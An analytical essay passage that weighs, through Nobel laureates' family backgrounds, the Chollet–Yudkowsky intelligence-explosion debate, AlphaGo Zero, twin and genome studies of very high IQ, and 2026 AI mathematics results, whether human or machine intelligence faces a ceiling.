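In *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* (2024), Novosad, Asher and colleagues traced the occupations of the fathers of all 739 Nobel laureates in the sciences from 1901 to 2023, and used them to estimate how each family ranked in income and education in its own country at the time (*The Missing Scientists*, 2026). The average father was at the 87th percentile for income and the 90th for education (IAPS, *Unveiling the Hidden Barriers*, 2024).

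Access has improved. Chemistry World reports that the average laureate came from the 92nd income percentile in 1901 and comes from the 85th today. If laureates came only from the top of the income scale, and evenly within that range, the pool would have roughly doubled, from the top 16 percent of families to the top 30 percent. At this rate, family background would stop mattering in 688 years.

That projection makes the doubtful assumption that with equal opportunity the average laureate would come from the 50th percentile. Suppose that family status correlates with a child's ability at 0.4 (an invented figure), that ability correlates with achievement at 0.5 as before, and that family status affects achievement only through ability.

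1. Family status then correlates with achievement at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
2. A one-in-a-million achiever is about 4.75 standard deviations above average, so the expected status of the family is 0.2 × 4.75 = 0.95 above average.
3. Families vary widely around that figure. Averaging their percentiles gives about the 75th.

So perhaps half or more of the gap between the 50th percentile and the 87th would remain even if money bought no opportunities. But some of the correlation between status and ability comes from how children are treated, such as better food and teaching, so circumstances could account for a larger share than this suggests. The fall from the 92nd percentile to the 85th also took little more than a century, which is too fast for a change in inherited ability to explain.

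Novosad and colleagues found that access was much less equal between countries than within them, and that the gap between countries had hardly narrowed. Similarly, Olympiad entrants from poor countries later published far less than entrants from rich countries with the same scores.

People from poorer homes who get into science may still have their achievements overlooked. *Climbing the Ivory Tower* (Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues, 2024) studied the family backgrounds of American academics over seven decades. Professors from poorer homes published as much on average as their colleagues and introduced more new scientific concepts. But other researchers cited them less, and they received fewer awards and Nobel nominations. Counting prizes therefore understates their achievements, as well as what they might have gone on to do.

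### What lost talent does to the argument from prodigies

Nobody knows how much of the gap between early promise and adult achievement is due to how prodigies are treated. Acceleration seems to make little difference to how happy people are at 50, and the evidence on the effects of labels is poor. Family income and country, by contrast, appear to determine whether many able people enter the fields in which they could become eminent. Sidis had most of these advantages, including two educated parents and a place at Harvard, so he is a poor example of talent wasted for lack of opportunity, which is the best-documented kind of waste.

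Like the Olympiad results, this supports a moderate form of the claim about surroundings, in which ability still matters but circumstances keep many people far below what they could achieve. What people are seen to achieve therefore understates what their ability could produce.

Schooling also makes careers weaker evidence for the claim that achievement levels off above a threshold IQ. If schools bore and isolate children more as their IQs rise, achievement could level off at 155 because of the schools, and better schools would move the supposed threshold. Hollingworth described her best range as applying to "the world as it now exists".

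The smaller problem for the human limit claim is that not everyone gets to compete. The ablest person among a billion would be only about 6 IQ points above the ablest among 100 million, so letting ten times as many people compete would not by itself raise the top very much. Lack of training is a more serious problem. Someone who has the ability to be the best mathematician alive but left school at 12 adds nothing to the record of what human minds can do, and that record is the only evidence available to anyone arguing from achievement. The general limit claim is weaker still, because a record that does not reliably show the limits of the people in it can't show the limits of every other possible mind.

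## From human lives to the limits of machine intelligence

François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, used the lives of gifted people to draw a conclusion about machines. His 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people.

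Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had warned of such an explosion for years, answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The part of Chollet's argument that concerns people has four steps:

1. If the brain decided how well people solve problems, those with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and "would take over the world".
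2. They don't.
3. So people's surroundings hold them back, not their brains.
4. So a machine with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

Chollet also argues that an IQ of 170 is worth no more than one of 130, but he ignores the base rates discussed earlier. We should not expect people with extreme IQs to take over the world, because most of them would lead lives no historian would notice even if more intelligence always helped.

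The historian Richard Carrier made a similar argument in 2009, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*. He wrote that people "ten times smarter" than him don't produce more discoveries or technology. He offered no data, and an IQ scale only ranks people, so nobody can be ten times smarter on it. He expected machines to outthink people within 50 to 100 years. He believed that intelligence has a ceiling but put it above the human level, so his view doesn't support the general limit claim.

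Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, agreed with Chollet that influential people rarely owe their influence to intelligence alone, and gave Sidis as his example. But he thought that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up science. A machine could therefore matter a great deal without being cleverer than Sidis or anyone else.

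### Bottlenecks

Chollet compared the brain to a factory conveyor belt. Speeding up the belt doesn't raise output if the rest of the line can't keep up. He had good evidence that the rest of the line matters. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing, and couldn't have become a physicist.

That shows that a brain needs the right surroundings, but not that a better brain would gain nothing from the surroundings people have now. Among the Mathematical Olympiad contestants, both ability and surroundings made a difference.

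Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster. We can work out what that guess assumes. If a share *w* of a project's time is spent waiting for things that faster thought can't speed up, such as experiments, deliveries and permits, then thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000).

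| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times |

So Yudkowsky's guess requires waiting to take up only about 2 percent of AI research. Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in that research requires waiting to take up nearly all of it. Neither measured that share. Pure mathematics presumably belongs near the top of the table and drug trials near the bottom, so the surroundings claim could be mostly wrong about machines in one field and mostly right in another.

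Chollet pictures an AI in a single human body, which makes its surroundings seem more important than they need to be. Software can run in many copies at once. Boredom at school, loneliness and newspaper reporters may have held back some gifted children but would not hold back software, though a lack of money, equipment or permission still could.

### Von Neumann, chimpanzees and Go

Yudkowsky's first counterexamples came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had answered Chollet by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. They show that some very intelligent people solve problems that everyone else had failed to solve. But all three are famous because of what they achieved, so using them as evidence has the same selection problem as using Sidis.

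He used von Neumann better later in the reply, when he imagined a mind with a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's that could think a million times faster. Such a mind could do enormous things in one possible world, but little more than von Neumann did in another. The real von Neumann, with a brain of ordinary size, would have had much the same career in either. His career therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 1, as does Sidis's life, so we can't use either to work out which world we live in.

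Yudkowsky then gave a biological reason why people make a poor sample of possible minds. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) would have all ten. Natural selection would hardly favour any one of the genes, because it would be useless without the other nine, and few carriers would have them all. Complicated machinery must therefore be almost universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Yudkowsky compared humanity to cars of a single make and model, since even geniuses can't have whole mental organs that other people lack.

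This seems right, so it is risky to extrapolate from people to minds with a different design. But differences among people can still have large effects, just as a blocked fuel line can make one car slower than another of the same design.

He next argued that Chollet's reasoning would also rule out human beings. A chimpanzee could have observed that even the cleverest chimpanzees built no rockets, and concluded that nobody would ever walk on the Moon.

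A defender of Chollet might reply that the step from chimpanzees to people can happen only once. People can follow any set of instructions, with pencil and paper if necessary, so no kind of reasoning is closed to them in principle. In practice, some instructions take too long to follow. In 2017 the company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A person working out one of its moves by hand, at one multiplication every ten seconds, would need several million years, so nobody could play a game that way.

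AlphaGo Zero was also Yudkowsky's main example of a machine passing the human maximum. It was given the rules of Go but no human games, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person, although people had studied the game for more than 2,000 years. So the limit of human skill at Go was below the limit of possible skill. Anyone who thinks the two limits are the same in science or strategy has to explain why those fields differ from Go.

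Unlike most real-world problems, Go has rules that never change, a board both players can see in full, and a clear winner. A computer can also play a game in seconds, and AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million in three days of training. Somebody testing a drug or running an election campaign can't make five million attempts, and may wait years to learn whether one worked.

The three days also followed a long human effort. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level.

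Mathematics is somewhere between Go and an election campaign. A machine can quickly check whether a proof is right if it is written in a suitable formal language. But no list of legal moves leads to an interesting theorem, and the number of possible statements is unlimited. If machines also surpassed the best mathematicians, it would be much harder to dismiss Go as a special case.

Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole, rather than any single mind, solves hard problems, including the problem of building AI. Yudkowsky pointed to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and discussed their moves in an online forum. Thousands of brains evidently don't add up to one brain thousands of times as able, since people have to share their ideas slowly, in words. But chess suits a lone expert unusually well, whereas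 Kasparov could not have built a jet engine by himself.

### Ceilings from mathematics and physics

The general claim about limits can also be argued from mathematics, without relying on human lives. Chollet cited the *no free lunch theorem*, which states that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing on average across all possible problems. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, no machine could be more generally intelligent than people.

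Predicting coin throws shows why the theorem doesn't rule out a mind that predicts better than a person. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, gives the probability that the next throw is heads as (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. If 16 throws have alternated between heads and tails, starting with heads, the rule gives 9/18, or one half, but a person would notice the pattern and bet on heads. Over all possible sequences, the person and the rule do equally well, because most sequences have no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, so the person does better in it. Another mind could do better still by spotting patterns that people miss.

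Carrier expected limits from quantum mechanics and from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Such limits surely exist, and Yudkowsky accepted that no mind can expand faster than light. But they are far above human ability. Light, for example, is three million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals, which travel at about 100 metres a second. To support the general limit claim, someone would have to show that a physical or mathematical limit lies close to the level of the most intelligent people, and neither Chollet nor Carrier tried to.

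### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has long argued that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an improving AI would pass through the human range almost before anyone noticed.

In a comment on a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon pointed out that a scale of the design effort a mind requires may look very different from a scale of what the mind can accomplish. Evolution took millions of years to turn an ancestral ape into a human being and needed no new design to produce Einstein, but Einstein solved problems that the village idiot could not have understood. The post's writer replied that this was a fair point and added that accomplishments also depend on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, he would look far less intelligent than the other.

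The psychiatrist Scott Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but he changed his mind after reading the work of Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI at the research group AI Impacts. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on his blog, sets out the conflict. In field after field, programs had taken decades to get from mediocre human play to the best human play. AI Impacts later collected these figures:

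| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

(For chess, AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* counts about four decades of beating ever better players before a program passed Kasparov.)

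These times show that the range is not always negligible. They are a poor measure of its size, though, because they also depend on how fast computers were improving and how many people were working on the problem. Three years for photographs and fifty for chess doesn't necessarily mean that people differ less in how well they see than in how well they play chess.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, had already explained why similar brains could perform very differently. She imagined a yard of rocket cars built to the same design, some of which can hardly move because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's work might turn the slowest into one of the fastest, but that doesn't mean that someone who has just built her own equally slow car is also an afternoon away from a rocket car. Grace noted that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed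 the level of dead people long ago without then quickly passing the level of living people.

Harmful mutations could affect people the way the broken tanks affect the cars. New mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only slowly, so people would always differ in ability, no matter how hard it was to improve the basic design. If this is the main reason people differ, the most able people are those with the fewest harmful mutations, and their ability doesn't show how much better another design could be.

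Alexander was not fully satisfied with that, and suggested that most people may use their brains very inefficiently for tasks such as chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. To do her homework, she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which runs painfully slowly. Great chess players may have found a way to use more of their brains' power directly.

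Alexander also considered the possibility that Yudkowsky is wrong and the range of human intelligence is immense. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample was at least 550 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's, a gap similar to the one among the men. But brain size is only weakly related to intelligence among people, and he called it a very rough guide.

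Chollet's argument needs a wide range of human ability in which extra ability hardly matters, and the studies of gifted children don't show one. If the range is narrow, human lives cover too little of the scale for anyone to extrapolate from them with confidence. If it is wide, they cover more of the scale, but more ability continues to bring more achievement as far up as tests can measure.

### The genetics of very high intelligence

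Genetic studies bear directly on whether the ablest people are near the biological limit of intelligence. They might be if they owed their ability to rare "genes for genius". But if they merely have somewhat more of the common variants that each raise ability a little, a person could in principle have many more of those variants than they do.

In *Thinking positively*, Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015) used test scores from three million Swedish conscripts to find out whether high intelligence has causes of its own. They picked men in the top 5 percent, with IQs above about 125, and compared their scores with their brothers'. The high scorers averaged 1.98 standard deviations above the mean. Their identical twins averaged 1.39, their fraternal twins 0.95 and their other brothers 0.81.

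Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary. Both kinds usually grow up together, so genes are the most likely reason the identical twins scored higher. Dividing by 1.98 gives 0.70 for identical twins and 0.48 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives 0.44, a rough estimate of how much of the gap between the high scorers and the average man is due to genes.

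Identical twins were not more than twice as alike as fraternal twins, which is evidence against the theory that genius depends on rare combinations of genes. If it did, identical twins would be more than twice as alike, because a fraternal twin would rarely inherit the whole combination. Shakeshaft and colleagues concluded that high intelligence is the upper end of the normal range and has the same causes as the rest of that range. Their fuller estimate of the genetic share for the top group was 0.40, compared with 0.58 for differences among all the twins. They regarded the results as similar, but the margins of error don't quite overlap. They also warned that higher cut-offs might give different results.

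Zabaneh and colleagues (2018), in *A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence*, compared the DNA of 1,238 people from the top 0.03 percent of intelligence with that of 8,172 ordinary people. The genetic correlation between extreme intelligence and intelligence in the general population was 0.86, so mostly the same variants seem to influence both. Variants in the gene ADAM12 were linked to extreme intelligence, but studies of the normal range had not found the same link.

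The abstract gives this group a mean IQ of about 170, which is too high on the modern scale. On a bell curve, the top 0.03 percent begins at about 151 and averages about 156. *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence* reports IQs above 147 for people selected with the same cut-off. The results therefore concern people like those in SMPY's 1-in-10,000 group, not people far beyond them.

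Some evidence also supports Grace's analogy of broken fuel tanks. Spain and colleagues (2016) found hints that extremely intelligent people carry fewer rare genetic variants than chance would predict, as we would expect if such variants are usually harmful. The evidence is weak because no single variant stood out reliably.

### An IQ of 1,000

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who also wrote about Anne Roe's scientists, started from the idea that many small genetic effects add up. According to Alexander, Hsu calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average, with IQs of roughly 1,000.

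The calculation behind such a number is like counting heads in coin tosses. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and each person has an even chance of getting the helpful version of each. The average person then has 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of √10,000 ÷ 2, or 50. Somebody with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations.

In this model, one person in a million has about 5,240 helpful versions. The luckiest of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived would have had about 5,340. Since upbringing also affects intelligence, the most intelligent people would have had fewer than that. On these assumptions, the most intelligent people have little more than half the helpful versions that human DNA could give them, and the human limit claim is badly wrong.

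The assumption that intelligence depends on many small genetic effects is sound. Savage and colleagues (2018) found 242 largely separate variants linked to intelligence, and a score built from all their results predicted only about 5 percent of the differences in intelligence between people. But it is doubtful that these effects keep adding up far beyond the level of anyone who has ever lived. Height is also influenced by many variants of small effect. If their effects kept adding up, a man with every variant that increases height would be a hundred standard deviations, or about seven metres, taller than average, but his heart and bones would fail long before he reached that height of nearly nine metres.

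So the figure of 1,000 can't be taken literally. But if even a tenth of the extrapolated gain were possible, a person could be ten standard deviations above average, with an IQ of 250, the same figure that Sidis's admirers made up for him. The genetic evidence makes it unlikely that the most intelligent people have reached the limit of human biology, but it doesn't show how far beyond them the limit lies.

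### Why people are not cleverer already

If people could be much more intelligent, and intelligence is useful, we might expect evolution to have made them so. Hills and Hertwig (2011), in *Why aren't we smarter already*, argued that there were good reasons why it had not. They were writing about drugs that improve attention or memory, and they objected to the idea that more of a mental ability is always better.

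Hills and Hertwig used memory as one example. Seemingly trivial changes to the chemistry of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new memories, would improve it. They asked why those changes have not already evolved if better memory brings only benefits. Presumably the changes also have drawbacks. Somebody who remembers every detail of a hundred conversations may find it harder to see what the conversations had in common.

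The body also limits intelligence. Hills told the Association for Psychological Science that intelligence involves such trade-offs just as height does, since most hearts could not pump blood high enough for a person eight feet tall. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy, though it makes up only about 2 percent of the body's weight. That demand would have been a serious burden for people who were often short of food.

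These arguments explain well why the average person is not more intelligent, but they are weaker support for the human limit claim. Evolution favoured whatever left the most descendants in the past, when food was scarce and there were no caesareans. A brain that needed too much food then, or was too large for a safe birth, might be viable now. Chollet also mentioned a link between very high IQ and mental illness, which would be another such drawback, but the better studies find no general link at the IQ levels they can test.

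The evolution of the human brain may even be evidence against a ceiling on intelligence. Over the last few million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size despite the disadvantages of larger brains, and Yudkowsky infers that the extra brain brought growing benefits. Civilisation then appeared very soon, in evolutionary terms, after people became capable of it. That is some reason to think that people have close to the minimum intelligence a species needs to build a civilisation, since no less intelligent species built one first.

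None of the biological limits applies to machines. The birth canal doesn't limit the size of a computer, and a large data centre can draw hundreds of millions of watts, whereas a brain runs on about 20.

### Rounder, not taller

In March 2026 Chollet returned to the subject with an argument that no longer depends on the lives of gifted people. The economist Noah Smith quotes it in a 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet thinks intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", though he says many people imagine it as a quantity like height, which can increase without limit. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

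A guessing game shows what such a bound would mean. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,000 and the other asks yes-or-no questions. The best strategy is to halve the possibilities each time, which takes at most ten questions, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Nobody, however intelligent, can be sure of finding the number in nine. A player who splits the possibilities 60 to 40 each time may need about 14, so even a superintelligence could save her only about four questions.

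Chollet conceded that clever people are not quite at the bound. He also granted that machines have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of the same benefits from external tools. His argument is the closest thing to a serious modern defence of the general limit claim, but it depends on how close people are to the bound, and he gave no measurement of that. AlphaGo Zero's results suggest that the best Go players were far below it.

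Smith himself had suggested a year earlier that people may be near the maximum in a few things, such as judging from very little information. He wrote that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to have lunch, which may be a choice no one can make superhumanly well.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, make a more testable version of this claim. They think many important tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. If a coin comes up heads 70 percent of the time, anyone who has noticed the bias can guess heads every time and be wrong 30 percent of the time, and no greater intelligence could do better. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained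 people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

Chaos could produce the same limit even in a world without chance. Smith points out that in a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error about the future. If the error doubles every day, even the most intelligent forecaster would need measurements about a thousand times as precise to forecast ten days further ahead, because 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000.

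But people aren't necessarily near the limit in a task just because it is hard. Some forecasters consistently do better than others, so most people must be short of the limit in forecasting. We can find out how far the best teams are from it by having them and the machines forecast the same events and comparing their scores over several years. Even if people turn out to be unbeatable at predicting elections, they may still be far from the limit in designing medicines.

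The philosopher David Thorstad gives a different reason to expect diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in fields such as chess, Go and weather forecasting has improved only at a roughly steady rate. Each further gain of the same size has therefore needed several times as much computing power as the one before.

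This is good evidence that progress takes a lot of resources, but it is less clear that each step is small. Chess ratings are built so that every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Whether its returns are diminishing depends on whether we care about its rating or its odds.

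Smith's own answer to Chollet is that external tools such as notebooks and ordinary computers can store a million measurements, but a person still has to understand any pattern in them and explain it to colleagues in words. Some patterns may be too complicated for people to understand and explain, even though they aren't random. Human language seems to be one of them. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that govern it, and AI systems learned to use it without any rules that people can write down. Smith doesn't claim to know that much of biology or economics is like language, but if it is, machines could make discoveries that no team of people could make with notebooks.

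### New theorems and an unchanged economy

By 2026 Go was no longer the main example of a machine outdoing the best people. Smith reports that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and that Tao had used AI to help understand the solution. Another important result, in quantum cryptography, came at about the same time. The best models also had little difficulty solving problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

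These results count heavily against the general limit claim. Mathematics is much more open-ended than Go. To refute the claim outright, though, a machine would have to do as well in most other intellectual work. Smith thinks machines smarter than people clearly exist, although he says their abilities are uneven and people are still better at some tasks. He adds that people tend to lose these advantages almost as fast as anyone can identify them. Anyone defending the claim now has to rely on the tasks that people still do best.

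The same results are irrelevant to the threshold claim, which is only about people, and barely relevant to the human limit claim. If a machine proves a theorem that no person could prove, the proof shows that the theorem was provable, but not what a better human brain would have managed.

The effects on the economy look very different. Smith describes productivity growth as decent but unremarkable and sees no large disruption of employment, even though data centres are booming and most people use AI daily. Long-distance trucking, which many expected machines to take over before mathematics, employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance for the limited effect. The investor Clifford Sosin argues that a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts, but that new facts have to come from contact with the world.

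If they are right, something like the surroundings claim holds for machines as well as people, and what a mind achieves depends on laboratories, permits, data and other people's willingness to act on its advice. But it would be a mistake to infer a limit on intelligence from the growth figures, as reporters once inferred a limit on Sidis's mind from his wages, because a proof in algebra doesn't raise anyone's output, however hard it was to find.

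It is also still early for AI. American cities had electric power stations in the 1880s, but factories didn't get most of the productivity gains until the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Smith expects that AI could bring large gains even if no machine becomes much cleverer than an able person, because companies can build more data centres and run more copies. The number of able people, by contrast, depends on the birth rate, which is falling.
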